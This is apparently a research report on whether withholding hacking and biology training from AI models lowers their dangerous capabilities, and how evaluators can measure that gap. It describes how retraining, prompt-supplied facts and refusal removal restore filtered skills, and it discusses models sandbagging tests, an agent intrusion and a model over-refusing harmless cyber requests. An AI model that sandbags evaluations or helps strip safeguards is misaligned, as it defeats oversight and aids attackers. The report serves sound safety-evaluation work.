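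305 million tokens is not much, less than 0.06% of the models' pretraining data, and O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that anyone who can run a hundred steps of training can probably run thousands. They think good training material would be harder to get than computing power. Building the WMDP tests and datasets cost more than $200,000, and those contain only harmless substitutes for dangerous knowledge. Assembling dangerous material would take more expertise. This is plausible, but nobody has measured how much material an attacker would need or how good it would have to be.

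O'Brien and colleagues also tried to strengthen the filter by teaching the model false information about risky biology. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite the papers to include errors, then added the results to mid-training. This made little difference to the model's resistance, and on some tests it raised the model's score. The researchers suspect that the fake papers still made the model more familiar with biology, which helped it guess.

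Models of DNA show a similar weakness. The Arc Institute excluded viruses that infect humans, other animals or plants from the training data for Evo 2, a model that predicts genetic sequences much as a language model predicts text. In 2025 Black and colleagues trained it further on viruses that infect humans, and it became better at predicting sequences from viruses it had not been trained on, though this is still far from designing a virus that works.

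### Supplying the facts in a prompt

A user may not need to retrain a filtered model if the missing information is available elsewhere. To test this, O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of biology papers. Each model answered the questions once without the relevant abstract in its prompt and once with it. The filtered models did well when the abstract was included.

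Models with circuit breaking often failed to give the answer even when it was in the prompt, because circuit breaking disrupts how the model processes harmful text, wherever the text comes from. Filtering and circuit breaking therefore cover different weaknesses, and models with both resisted attacks best overall. No combination withstood an attacker who retrained the model and also supplied the abstract in the prompt.

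This experiment is limited evidence about misuse, because the questions were meant to be trivial for anyone who had read the abstract, and the models mostly had to find an answer on the page. O'Brien and colleagues point out that somebody who can find the right paper can usually read it without a model's help. The risk would be greater if a filtered model could combine dozens of papers into a workable plan, which a model with 6.9 billion parameters cannot do. Current frontier models are much better at this kind of work, but no published test shows how well one would do it after filtering.

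Token removal might make it harder for a model to use information in a prompt, because a model that was never trained on the words of a subject may not understand a passage about it. Rathi and Radford noticed that their filtered models could repeat medical terms from a question but almost always misused them. But they did not test the models with a reference text, and they raise the possibility that larger models could learn a missing subject from a few examples in a prompt.

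### Can a filtered model still learn to refuse?

Developers usually want a model to decline a dangerous request even when it could not answer properly. A long-standing concern is that filtering makes this harder, because a model with no knowledge of a subject may fail to identify questions about it.

Rathi and Radford tested this by training their models to refuse health questions and answer everything else. The model with token removal refused new health questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing noticeably more ordinary ones. The document-filtered model refused ordinary questions almost as often as health questions.

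The proposed explanation is that refusing only requires a model to detect unfamiliar material. After token removal, all medical words are unfamiliar, which gives the model an easy rule to learn. But the filtered models had trouble distinguishing neurology from infectious disease, so a developer would probably struggle to make a model refuse questions about one and answer questions about the other.

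Filtering seems to work less well on behaviour than on knowledge. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) describes models whose developers filtered harmful and toxic web pages out of the training data and rewrote others in a safer form. O'Brien and colleagues tested several of these models and found that the filtered ones were not consistently harder to retrain into harmful behaviour than unfiltered ones. Other researchers have found that filtering out toxic text can make a model easier to trick.

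O'Brien and colleagues think the difference comes from what the model has to learn. A specific laboratory finding appears in few documents, and a model that never reads them cannot know it. Rudeness and willingness to help with a bad request don't depend on any particular fact, so a model can pick them up almost anywhere.

### Why do these results look better than the hacking cases?

Removing hacking data from K3.1 Pro left most of the model's improvement intact, while the best filters discussed in this section reduced scores to chance. These results differ in at least five ways, and researchers have tested only some of them.

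| Difference | Filtering experiments | Hacking cases | Tested? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model size | Up to 6.9 billion parameters | 2.8 trillion for K3.1 Pro | Partly, up to 1.8 billion |
| Stage | From the start of pretraining | Mid-training and post-training for K3.1 Pro | Partly, in models up to 521 million |
| Type of test | Facts and text prediction | Working exploits | No |
| Subject | Harmless substitutes | Hacking itself | No |
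| Reinforcement learning | None reported | A large stage | No |

The effect of model size is the hardest to interpret because the evidence is mixed. Filtering removed more knowledge from larger models, as the slowdown figures show. But Rathi and Radford found that larger models needed less retraining, relative to their pretraining, to regain it. They warn that filtering could become less effective at larger scales if very large models can learn a subject from the few examples a filter misses. Experiments with models hundreds of times smaller than K3.1 Pro cannot show whether this would happen.

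The timing of the filtering probably explains part of the difference. If a delay of 40% makes a filter ten times less effective, removing data only after pretraining should be far less effective still. By then, pretraining may already have exposed K3.1 Pro to a great deal of text about exploits. But the evidence on timing comes from medical text, and the effect on a practical skill could be larger or smaller.

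The type of test matters because a filter can only remove information that someone wrote down. WMDP tests factual knowledge, and the answers to most of its questions appear in a limited number of papers, but exploit writing depends heavily on skills that a model can learn from ordinary programming. Rathi and Radford recognise this gap in their own work. Their classifier looks for text about medicine, but some text may improve a dangerous skill without mentioning the subject.

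Nobody has published a version of these experiments for hacking. O'Brien and colleagues used documents about hacking as examples of text their classifier should keep, since they wanted it to flag only biology. An equivalent experiment would exclude security material throughout pretraining and then test whether the model can write exploits. A model with 6.9 billion parameters could hardly do that even without filtering.

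The most important untested difference may be reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward. O'Brien and colleagues skipped even basic training as an assistant, because their tests needed only short answers. Rathi and Radford taught their models to chat by showing them good examples, but did not use reinforcement learning. Moonshot saw K3.1 Pro's hacking scores rise during reinforcement learning.

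Reinforcement learning can teach a model things that nobody wrote down. A model that practises on thousands of programming tasks learns which approaches work, and some of those approaches will also work in a cyberattack. It is much less likely to discover which mutations appeared in a particular virus experiment, because programming tasks don't depend on the answer. Filtering may therefore remain more effective for biology than for hacking, even in a frontier model, at least until developers begin using reinforcement learning to train models on laboratory work.

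## How do evaluators tell an intended gap from spillover?

A model's score on a hacking test depends on its general capability, whether it practised hacking in training, whether safeguards interfered, and how hard the testers worked to elicit its best performance. To measure the effect of withholding that practice, an evaluator has to separate it from the other three influences, any of which could easily be larger.

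### Training the model twice

The most reliable method is for the developer to train two versions of one model, withhold the hazardous material from only one, and give both the same test. The difference between the scores is the intended gap.

Everything except the withheld training has to stay the same between the two versions of the model, including the starting weights, computing power and test conditions. The amount of training is hard to keep equal. If a developer removes a tenth of the training tasks and doesn't replace them, the model gets less practice overall and may end up slightly worse at everything. If the developer replaces them with more coding tasks, those may restore some of the hacking skill. Chen and colleagues kept the amount equal in their filtering experiment by training each pair of models on the same number of documents. A developer can also run general benchmarks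 on both versions. If they score about the same on everything except hacking, the gap is probably due to the missing material.

The test also needs enough problems. When two models score around 50% and each tries n problems once, the standard error of the difference (a measure of how much it varies by chance) is roughly:

√(0.5 / n)

A gap usually has to be about twice its standard error before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. That is about 31 percentage points on a test of 21 problems, the likely size of Moonshot's. It falls to 10 points with 200 problems and to about 5 with the 869 in ExploitGym. Comparing the two versions problem by problem narrows these margins somewhat. But a bigger test can't remove the differences between training runs, so a careful developer would train several copies of each version.

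Training a second version of a frontier model for comparison is expensive. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Reflection AI ran reinforcement learning for Beam, its first open-weight model, on about 10,500 processors for four weeks. A second version would require repeating that run. A developer that withholds material only in post-training can reuse the pretrained model, but one that filters the pretraining data has to pay for pretraining twice. Researchers usually avoid this cost by using small models, but these can barely write exploits, so both versions would score near zero.

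Developers probably have reasons besides cost for publishing so few of these comparisons. The version with nothing withheld is more dangerous, and somebody has to keep it secure. The result may also be unflattering, as when Moonshot found that most of K3.1 Pro's improvement survived filtering. Moonshot had an unfiltered version to test, but a developer that avoids hacking tasks from the beginning, as Anthropic says it did with Opus 5, has none unless it trains one specially.

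### Predicting the score from general capability

Without a second version, an evaluator can try to predict how it would have scored:

1. Collect models whose developers withheld nothing.
2. Plot each model's hacking score against an index of general capability, and fit a line.
3. Use the line to predict the new model's hacking score from its place on the index.
4. Subtract the measured score from the prediction. The remainder is an estimate of the intended gap.

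In an invented example, the line predicts a hacking score of 40 for a model at 150 on the index, and two more points for each index point above that:

predicted score = 40 + 2 × (index − 150)

A developer withholds hacking material from an old model at 150 and from its successor at 160.

| Model | General index | Predicted score | Measured score | Estimated gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 150 | 40 | 32 | 8 |
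| New | 160 | 60 | 50 | 10 |

The hacking score rose by 18 points, but the line predicts a rise of 20 from general progress alone, so the gap widened from 8 points to 10. It also widened on the log-odds scale, from 0.35 to 0.41. The higher score is therefore not a sign that withholding is failing. The new model is better at hacking than the old one because general progress added more skill than withholding took away.

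A straight line can't hold forever, since this one reaches 100% at an index of 180. Fitting the line to log-odds avoids that problem.

Ordinary models also scatter around any such line. If the scatter has a standard deviation of 6 points, about one ordinary model in 11 would fall at least 8 points below the line by chance, and about one in 21 would fall at least 10 points below. Neither gap in the example is convincing alone, and the 2-point widening means almost nothing. Two low scores in a row are better evidence than one, although successive models from the same developer tend to share quirks.

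### How closely does hazardous skill follow general capability?

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) measured this relationship for an earlier generation of models. They worried that developers would present ordinary capability gains as progress on safety. They put scores from 12 general benchmarks on a common scale and used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination along which the models differed most. Each model's value on that combination became its general capability score. Among 26 chat models, this score accounted for 70.8% of the variation in benchmark results.

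They then checked whether models that ranked high on general capability also ranked high on other tests. For WMDP, a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge, the rank correlation with general capability was 0.875 for biology, 0.86 for cybersecurity and 0.81 for chemistry. (The paper reports these as negative percentages because it gives models higher scores for having less of this knowledge.) At the time, more capable models usually had more hazardous knowledge.

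An evaluator could not use those correlations to estimate a gap, because a rank correlation predicts a model's rank, not its score. Even a correlation of 0.86 leaves about a quarter of the variation in ranks unexplained, so a withholding effect could easily go unnoticed. The models were also no stronger than roughly Llama 3 70B, and answering multiple-choice questions about security is very different from writing an exploit.

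Newer work gives mixed support for relying on one index. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes an analysis by Ilić and Gignac in which a single general factor accounted for 65.6% of the variation in benchmark results. *One Capability or Many* (2026) compares how well a single index and several factors predict each benchmark when it is left out. It reports that tests of structure and tests of prediction disagree about benchmarks of economic work.

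Separate scores for coding and long tasks would probably predict the hacking score better than a broad average that includes, say, graduate-level science questions. But the tests used for prediction can be too similar to hacking. If the index included a test of finding bugs in software, successful withholding might lower both the index and the hacking score, which would hide part of the gap.

UK AISI and CAISI already have one of the two measures a modern fit would need, a single scale for hacking ability. They combine results from many hacking tasks using a method based on item response theory, which estimates task difficulty and model ability together. A difference of 400 points on the scale means a tenfold difference in the odds of solving a task, so success rates of 32% and 76% on equally hard tasks are about 330 points apart. The institutes plot these scores against release dates. Plotting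 them against an index of general ability instead would show which models are weaker at hacking than their general ability suggests.

### Which models belong on the line?

The fit depends on the reference models, and it is hard to know which ones qualify. The sections on training data and hacking in Anthropic's report on Opus 4.8 didn't mention that cyber tasks had been left out of training. Anyone who fitted a line before Anthropic disclosed this in July would have treated Opus 4.8 as an ordinary model, which would have lowered the line and made later gaps look smaller. Including models with extra security training, like GPT-6 Cyber, raises the line and makes gaps look larger.

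A model can also fall far below the line when its developer has withheld nothing. The prediction method would have found a very large gap for Kimi K3, even though Moonshot had not removed hacking data from its training set.

This makes Opus 4.7 hard to interpret. In *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, thezvi summarises it as more capable than Opus 4.6 overall but similar at hacking. Anthropic had tried differential reduction on this model, which should produce this pattern if it works. The result is mildly encouraging, but after K3 it would be a mistake to read much more into it.

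### Can the pattern of sub-skills reveal a gap?

Evaluators can also look for one part of hacking that lags behind the rest, but the results can be ambiguous, as they are for Claude Sonnet 5. Anthropic reports that the model improved on Sonnet 4.6 in coding, research and professional work, and its hacking scores mostly rose too.

| Test, safeguards off | Sonnet 4.6 | Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench, average steps out of 16 (with prompts to continue) | 3.07 | 4.18 |
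| OSS-Fuzz, targets with any score | 31.6% | 54.5% |
| Firefox 147, tries with partial control | 8.8% | 13.2% |
| CyberGym, flaws reproduced | 65.2% | 52.7% |

In CyberGym, the model gets a general description of a known flaw in an open-source program and must trigger it. Sonnet 5 scored 12.5 points lower than its predecessor. With 1,507 tasks, the standard error of the difference is under 2 points, so chance does not explain the drop.

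Sonnet 5 may have got worse at reproducing flaws because it lacked practice, since Anthropic says it did not deliberately train the model on cybersecurity tasks. But this does not match the Opus and Kimi cases, where models without hacking practice were furthest behind at exploitation. Sonnet 5 got slightly better at the early steps of exploitation. Anthropic also found that Sonnet 5 refused more harmless cyber-related requests in its coding tool than Sonnet 4.6 did. If some of that caution remained during the test, it would have lowered the score.

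A dip in one sub-skill is generally weaker evidence than a low overall score against a good prediction. Models differ in their strengths for all sorts of reasons, and an evaluator who checks enough sub-skills will find a weak one. With ten independent sub-tests, there is a 40% chance that at least one shows a dip so large that it would occur by luck only one time in 20:

1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40

An uneven profile can also be normal for a model that hasn't yet mastered the hardest steps, like the models that stalled at V8's sandbox. It would be better evidence of an intended gap if the developer named the sub-skill it expected to lag before running the tests, then compared the results with those of ordinary models at the same general level.

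### Safeguards

Safeguards can lower a score far more than withholding does. Opus 4.8 reproduced 78.8% of the flaws in CyberGym without safeguards and, according to Anthropic, 1.0% with them. Opus 4.7 scored 73.1% without safeguards and 7.1% with them. Someone who had only the results with safeguards would conclude that the newer model was less capable at hacking, when in fact it was more capable and had tighter safeguards. Sonnet 5 scored zero with safeguards on in three of the four tests in the table above.

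Evaluators can't learn anything about training by comparing Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, because the two are the same model with different safeguards.

Developers of hosted models can switch off the classifiers that screen requests, but that doesn't undo the model's training to refuse. For its biology tests on Sonnet 5, Anthropic included a "helpful-only" version without that training. For the hacking tests, Anthropic states that safeguards were off but doesn't specify whether the model could still refuse. Outsiders who test an open model face a similar problem. Reflection AI reports that Beam refuses or redirects 88.9% of harmful requests, so a low hacking score from the released version could mean that it lacked the skill or that it declined to do the tasks.

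### Test effort and scoring

Weak elicitation can also look like a missing skill. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), a report on a family of open models, describes a test in which the security company Orange Cyberdefense Switzerland found that the models were of limited use for attacks and well below other common open models. One reason was that they didn't reliably produce output in the fixed formats that automated tools need. Better surrounding software could reduce this general weakness without teaching the models anything about hacking.

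That surrounding software, called a scaffold, gives the model its tools and manages its attempts. *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (2026) warns that hacking benchmarks are not directly comparable because studies use different tasks, scaffolds and definitions of success. Even the same benchmark can vary, as the paper counts 898 problems in ExploitGym while Anthropic used 869. Anthropic's OSS-Fuzz chart for Sonnet 5 also includes results from an older scaffold.

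The way testers count successes can affect a score as much as the model does. In *It was in the system card*, the blogger onyxdigital points out that Irregular reports two results for GPT-5.6 Sol on CyScenarioBench. The model solved 7 of 11 scenarios (64%) at least once, but its average success rate across attempts was 28%. An evaluator who used one measure for a model with withheld training and the other for an ordinary model could find a 36-point gap even if the two models were identical.

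### Ceilings, floors and leaked answers

Easy tests hide gaps because models get nearly everything right with or without the withheld training. Anthropic dropped Cybench, a set of hacking contest challenges, from its Opus 4.8 report because recent models had largely saturated it. Tests that are too hard also hide gaps. Neither Sonnet 4.6 nor Sonnet 5 completed an exploit on Firefox 147 or ExploitBench, so those results can't show whether withholding training lowered Sonnet 5's chances of completing one. Partial credit for intermediate steps helps, as long as those steps matter for a real attack.

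Leaked test answers are harder to deal with because they can distort the result in either direction. If both versions of the model memorised solutions from the internet, both may score near the top, which hides a real gap. But a filter that removes writing about hacking will probably remove published solutions too. The filtered version then scores worse because it hasn't seen the answers, even if it is just as good at solving new problems. Comparing versions trained with and without the filtered material doesn't fix this, because that material includes the leaked answers. Testers need problems that are unpublished or that appeared after the training data ended.

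### Could a model underperform on purpose?

A model that recognises a test might deliberately do badly, a behaviour researchers call sandbagging. It might have learned, for example, that high scores on dangerous tasks lead to restrictions or more training. An evaluator who saw only the scores could easily mistake sandbagging for successful withholding.

There is no good evidence that sandbagging explains any of the gaps in this report's two main cases, but the conditions for it exist. Anthropic reports that Sonnet 5 mentioned being in a test much more often than earlier models did, and that tests could largely be distinguished from real use by the model's internal activity. The company found only modest effects on the model's behaviour, and its automated monitoring found no sandbagging, though Anthropic notes that it had little internal use of the model to monitor.

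Evaluators can check whether a model is hiding a skill by training it further. If it is, it should recover the skill quickly once training rewards success, with much less practice than a model that never had the skill would need. The check isn't perfect, because a model that nearly had the skill could also improve quickly.

### Worst-case fine-tuning

In August 2025, before releasing its open-weight gpt-oss models, OpenAI further trained the larger one, gpt-oss-120b, to find out how dangerous a capable attacker could make it. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) point out in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that most developers test only the version they release, even though an attacker can retrain it.

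To test an open model, OpenAI's researchers assumed an attacker who had technical expertise, suitable data and a computing budget of millions of dollars, but who could not build such a model from scratch. They played the attacker themselves, removing the model's refusals and then using the company's own reinforcement-learning methods to make separate versions as capable as possible in biology and in hacking. They compared these versions with other open models and with o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had judged to be below its "High" risk level. In biology, High means that a model could give a novice meaningful help with making a known biological threat.

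The biology version improved considerably. On one set of long-form questions, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the retrained version beat the expert baseline. Most of the gains came from removing refusals and better use of a web browser. The retrained model beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's biology tests and trailed it on the others.

The hacking version of gpt-oss barely improved on professional-level contest challenges. Its gain was within the margin of error, and it still scored below o3. On simulated networks, every model scored zero unless the researchers gave it hints. The team's other methods, such as letting the model choose among several possible next steps, added at most four percentage points. Refusals did not cause the low scores, because gpt-oss had never refused the hacking tests.

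According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed this testing and concluded that the model did not reach High in either field.

The researchers also looked at why the hacking attempts failed and found that most failures came from general problems, such as wasting time on slow commands, misusing tools or abandoning a promising approach too soon. Knowing the cause of failure helps evaluators judge whether withheld training explains a low score. If a model fails because it manages its time badly, more hacking practice may not help it much, so its low score is poor evidence that missing practice held it back. If it handles the general parts well but repeatedly fails at a step specific to exploitation, withholding becomes a more plausible explanation.

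### Did halving the biology data make a difference?

OpenAI had also cut several biology-related datasets for gpt-oss roughly in half before pretraining. It made no such cut for o4-mini, which scored about the same on general benchmarks, so comparing the two models gives a rough test of the cut's effect. Wallace and colleagues removed refusals from both models and compared them on biology. They expected o4-mini to do better, but gpt-oss scored about as well as its general ability predicted, and they concluded that the cut had no substantial effect.

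The two models differ in other ways, so a modest effect could have gone unnoticed. Halving a dataset is also much milder than removing it, since a model can still learn a fact from the remaining documents. The result is compatible with that of O'Brien and colleagues, who removed nearly all the risky biology and found a large effect. But if a developer states only that it "reduced" hazardous data, evaluators can infer little about the size of the gap.

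### What fine-tuning would add to a claim of withholding

The most informative test of a developer's claim to have withheld a skill would be to give the same further training to two versions of the model, one trained normally and one trained without practice in that skill. Suppose the normal version scores 90 at first and the other scores 80. If they score 92 and 91 after the further training, the missing practice was easy to replace. If they score 92 and 83, the second version still lacks something that the further training didn't supply.

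Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI had no version of gpt-oss trained on unfiltered data to retrain alongside the released one, so their study measured how capable the model could become, not how long a gap would last. It may also have understated the worst case, because they trained on fairly small datasets with simple tools and did not try further pretraining on the documents that had been filtered out, which they acknowledge could have made the model more capable. An attacker in late 2026 would also have better models to learn from.

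### What evidence do developers give?

In its report on Sonnet 5, Anthropic writes that any hacking skill the model shows "likely emerges from its general capabilities, rather than targeted training". The claim is plausible and reasonably hedged, but the report contains no direct test of it.

The main evidence that the hacking gains are spillover is Anthropic's statement that it did not deliberately train the model on cybersecurity tasks. The model could still have had an unknown amount of incidental practice, which Moonshot found in its own data only when it looked for it. Scores on three of the four hacking tests rose along with the general benchmarks, as one would expect if general progress were responsible. The fourth test, CyberGym, fits this explanation less well because the more capable model scored 12.5 points lower at triggering known flaws. Anthropic does not explain the drop.

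An outsider can't easily apply the prediction method either. Anthropic did not calculate its general capability index for Sonnet 5, because the model was weaker than others the company had already released. It also published no version with cyber training for comparison. Even if the claim is right, it concerns where the model's skill came from, so the intended gap could still be large, small or zero.

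One of the figures is probably also wrong. In May, Anthropic reported that Opus 4.8 scored nothing on 61.5% of OSS-Fuzz targets, but the Sonnet 5 report gives that failure rate as 38.5%. The two numbers add up to 100, so someone may have swapped successes and failures. Sonnet 5 scored nothing on 45.5% of targets, so if the May figure is correct, it did better than Opus 4.8 on this test, although Anthropic describes it as slightly less capable. Results for each target would quickly show which figure is right.

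### What would a developer have to publish?

For an outsider to check a claimed gap, the developer would have to publish:

- what it withheld, at which stage of training, and whether it replaced the missing material;
- hacking scores for versions with and without the withheld material, preferably from several training runs each;
- general capability scores for both versions, from an index that contains no hacking tests;
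- if there is no second version, the models behind its prediction and how widely they scatter around the line;
- results for each problem, with the number of attempts and the rule for counting a success;
- the test conditions, including time and token limits, the scaffold, and whether the model could still refuse;
- its checks for leaked answers and deliberate underperformance;
- scores for both versions after the same worst-case fine-tuning, with the training details going only to government testers.

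## What does withholding buy, and what does it cost?

Withholding training on a hazardous skill mostly delays the skill. If a model still learns to hack, but less well than it would have with full training, a later version will probably reach the level the developer was trying to avoid.

### How long is the delay?

UK AISI measures a model's hacking ability by how much time a human expert would need for the tasks the model can complete. UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time at hacking tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. In February 2026 the institute estimated that, for the best models available, the expert time had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024.

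Suppose the length doubles every D months, and withholding divides it by k. The withheld model then needs log₂(k) doublings to catch up with where full training would have put it:

delay = D × log₂(k)

Halving the task length (k = 2) costs one doubling, so it buys 4.7 months. Cutting it to a quarter buys 9.4 months.

When AI progress is faster, the same reduction in a model's hazardous skills delays them for less time. In November 2025, UK AISI had estimated that AI's offensive cyber capabilities were doubling every 8 months. Lyptus Research, an AI safety firm, puts the doubling time since 2024 at 5.7 months, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

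| Cut in task length | D = 4.7 months | D = 5.7 months | D = 8 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| By a fifth (k = 1.25) | 1.5 months | 1.8 months | 2.6 months |
| By a third (k = 1.5) | 2.7 months | 3.3 months | 4.7 months |
| By half (k = 2) | 4.7 months | 5.7 months | 8 months |
| By three quarters (k = 4) | 9.4 months | 11.4 months | 16 months |

Neither Anthropic nor Moonshot has published a value of k. The earlier rough estimate for Kimi K3.1 Pro was a delay of two to four weeks. At a doubling time of 4.7 months, that would mean a cut in task length of only 7% to 13%.

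### What the formula assumes

The formula assumes that progress follows a steady exponential, which UK AISI calls an imperfect model and not a prediction. Leaving out any single AI model moves the February estimate only slightly, to between 4.1 and 5.0 months. But the suite has only six tasks of eight hours or more, and few experts have timed themselves on those.

The doubling time has probably fallen since February. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both did much better than the trend predicted, and AISI could not tell whether they were exceptions or the start of a faster trend. AISI does not appear to have published a newer estimate. In December it called the progress since April "striking" and saw no evidence that it would slow, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test*. If the doubling time is now three months, withholding that halves the length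 of task a model can complete delays the capability by three months.

The formula also assumes that k stays the same from one generation to the next. If general training gradually closes the gap, k falls towards 1 and the delay shrinks. Even if k doesn't change, each new generation arrives 4.7 months late, so defenders' head start stays the same instead of growing.

Attackers may be able to recover some of the lost task length by spending more on tokens. UK AISI limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens so that results stay comparable over time, but recent models benefit a lot from larger budgets. Cheaper models also allow more attempts for the same money. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that, on tasks both models solved every time, DeepSeek's open V4-Pro cost $0.28 per task and Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50. At those prices, an attacker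 could run V4-Pro more than 40 times for the price of one Opus 4.5 run.

### Is a few months a lot?

Open models already trail closed ones. UK AISI found that GLM-5.2, an open model Z.ai released in June 2026, performed about as well as February's Opus 4.6 on short hacking tasks, and about as well as Opus 4.5, from the previous November, on simulated networks. The lag is therefore 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025.

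By that standard, halving the task length would be a big achievement, since it would roughly double the lag to between 9 and 12 months. A delay of two to four weeks would barely change the lag.

UK AISI describes the lag as preparation time, because defenders with access to the strongest closed models can find and fix flaws before similar abilities become available without safeguards. How much they gain from a few extra months depends on how quickly they can act. An actively maintained program can get a patch within days. An old system that nobody can patch is just as exposed at the end of the delay unless its owner replaces it or takes it offline.

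A developer of hosted models can also use the time to test its safeguards. Anthropic tried new automatic blocks on Opus 4.7, whose hacking skills it had attempted to reduce, before any broad release of its stronger Mythos-class models. It planned to apply what it learned to the later release, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7 with automated cybersecurity safeguards*. Mistakes in new safeguards matter less when the model is weaker. A weaker model may also need fewer blocks, so fewer harmless requests would be stopped.

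### Other developers can train the skill on purpose

An attacker can use any open model, so one developer's restraint delays attackers only until another developer releases an open model with the skill. The worldwide delay is the shorter of the D × log₂(k) months from the formula and the time until that release.

Z.ai took the opposite approach from Moonshot. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 to find vulnerabilities by having it practise cyber tasks in controlled environments. It then delayed releasing the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its security controls, and gave selected security partners early access. Z.ai released the weights in August and acknowledged that it could not control how people modified or used the model afterwards.

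Z.ai reports that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, ahead of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The comparison may overstate GLM-5.3's relative ability if the American models' safeguards were on.

So far, though, GLM-5.3 has not made Moonshot's choice pointless. K3.1 Pro scores higher than GLM-5.3 at writing exploits on both Moonshot's own test and ExploitBench, even though only Z.ai trained its model for hacking. General ability seems to have mattered more than specialised training. Moonshot would have a problem if Z.ai, or anyone else, gave the same training to an open model as capable as K3.1 Pro.

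### When the frontier is already high

Withholding also does little to protect a target that the weakened model can still break into. If full training would let a model handle tasks of length H, and an attack on a particular target is a task of length L, withholding protects that target only when:

H / k < L ≤ H

Suppose a fully trained model can carry out attacks that take up to 16 hours, and withholding training on hazardous skills cuts that to 8. Targets that take between 8 and 16 hours to break into are safer for a while. The model can still break into anything that takes less than 8 hours, and as that limit rises, this will include more and more ordinary networks.

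UK AISI's hardest test so far suggests that H is now very high. The institute spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company that does sensitive research. Its network has separate corporate, management and research sections, with endpoint protection and no deliberately planted way in. To pass, a model has to gain administrative control of the research systems. UK AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would pass, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

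In December the institute announced that two OpenAI models had solved its hardest cybersecurity simulation. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it finished. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

The test was easier than UK AISI had intended, because a configuration error gave the models access to internal systems from the start. The network also had no human defenders, and the testers had turned off one of Windows' main protections because it didn't work well in the simulation. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, from September, found that the model lacked the skills to attack fully hardened targets successfully. Both findings could be right if the models succeeded in UK AISI's test because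 of the missing defences and the better starting position.

The tests also turned off the safeguards, which the public versions of both models have. But the UK's National Cyber Security Centre expects open models with comparable hacking skills during 2027, based on a lag of 4 to 6 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range*. Counting from GPT-6 Astra's release in early September, that lag would end between January and March. If every leading open developer halved its models' task length, the formula would delay this to between late May and late July.

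The NCSC also thinks it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British companies' networks on their own. Even a model that can only complete tasks half as long may be able to compromise companies with weak security.

### What it costs defenders

Defenders need many of the same skills as attackers. Z.ai claims its GLM models have found more than 2,400 security flaws, over 1,000 of them critical or high in severity, including some in the Linux kernel. A developer that withholds hacking practice from its models gives up some of this defensive benefit.

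The clearest example of a defender going without help involves safeguards. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, Hugging Face wanted to use an AI model to investigate. Axios reports that guardrails on American frontier models blocked its requests, so the company used GLM-5.2 instead.

Withholding could cause a similar problem that is harder to fix. A developer can loosen safeguards for users it has vetted, as Anthropic does through its verification programme for security professionals, but it can't give them a skill the model never learned. Someone who needs that skill to defend a network would have to use a different model.

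Withholding may hurt defenders less than it first appears, because it seems to affect exploit writing more than bug finding, and bug finding is what most maintainers need. But security teams also write exploits to prove that a flaw is serious and to decide what to patch first. A team that receives hundreds of bug reports a week would miss a model's help with this.

### Does the model get worse at anything else?

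So far there is no sign that withholding causes a large loss in neighbouring skills. K3.1 Pro scored just behind Claude Opus 5.5 and well ahead of GPT-6 Astra on Terminal-Bench 4.0, according to Moonshot figures reported by Constantin. In the filtering experiments on biology and medicine, the models lost little outside the filtered subject. UK AISI similarly found in October that filtering was "effective and selective" for open protein models, but not necessarily durable against fine-tuning.

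Terminal-Bench scores can't rule out a smaller loss, because Moonshot has not published coding scores for a version trained with the hacking data. A broad coding test could also miss a decline in writing secure code, which is probably the skill most at risk. A model that has seen fewer examples of attacks on programs might leave more vulnerabilities in the code it writes. Nobody has published a test of this for K3.1 Pro or the Opus models, though one would be fairly easy to run.

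### False assurance

"We did not train it to hack" describes what a developer did, but people can easily think it describes what the model can do. News reports said Moonshot had curbed or cut its model's hacking skills. A company deciding whether to allow K3.1 Pro on its network might conclude that it is less dangerous than K3, even though K3.1 Pro scored more than twice as high on Moonshot's own exploit test.

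Withholding can increase the overall risk if it leads a developer to drop another protection. Suppose withholding reduces the chance that a model completes a certain attack from 50% to 40%, and classifiers block 90% of requests for it. With classifiers and full training, 5% of requests lead to a working attack. Adding withholding lowers that to 4%. But if the developer decides that withholding makes the classifiers unnecessary and removes them, the figure is 40%, eight times what it would have been with classifiers and full training.

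Anthropic gave Opus 5 classifiers that intervene less often than those on Fable 5, but it measured the model's hacking skills first. Such measurements are a much better reason for lighter safeguards than the absence of cyber training, provided the tests bring out what the model can do.

### Which frontier should an open model stay behind?

Moonshot says it aims not to release open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", according to The Indian Express. Under this policy, open models can keep getting better at hacking as long as they stay behind the best model anywhere.

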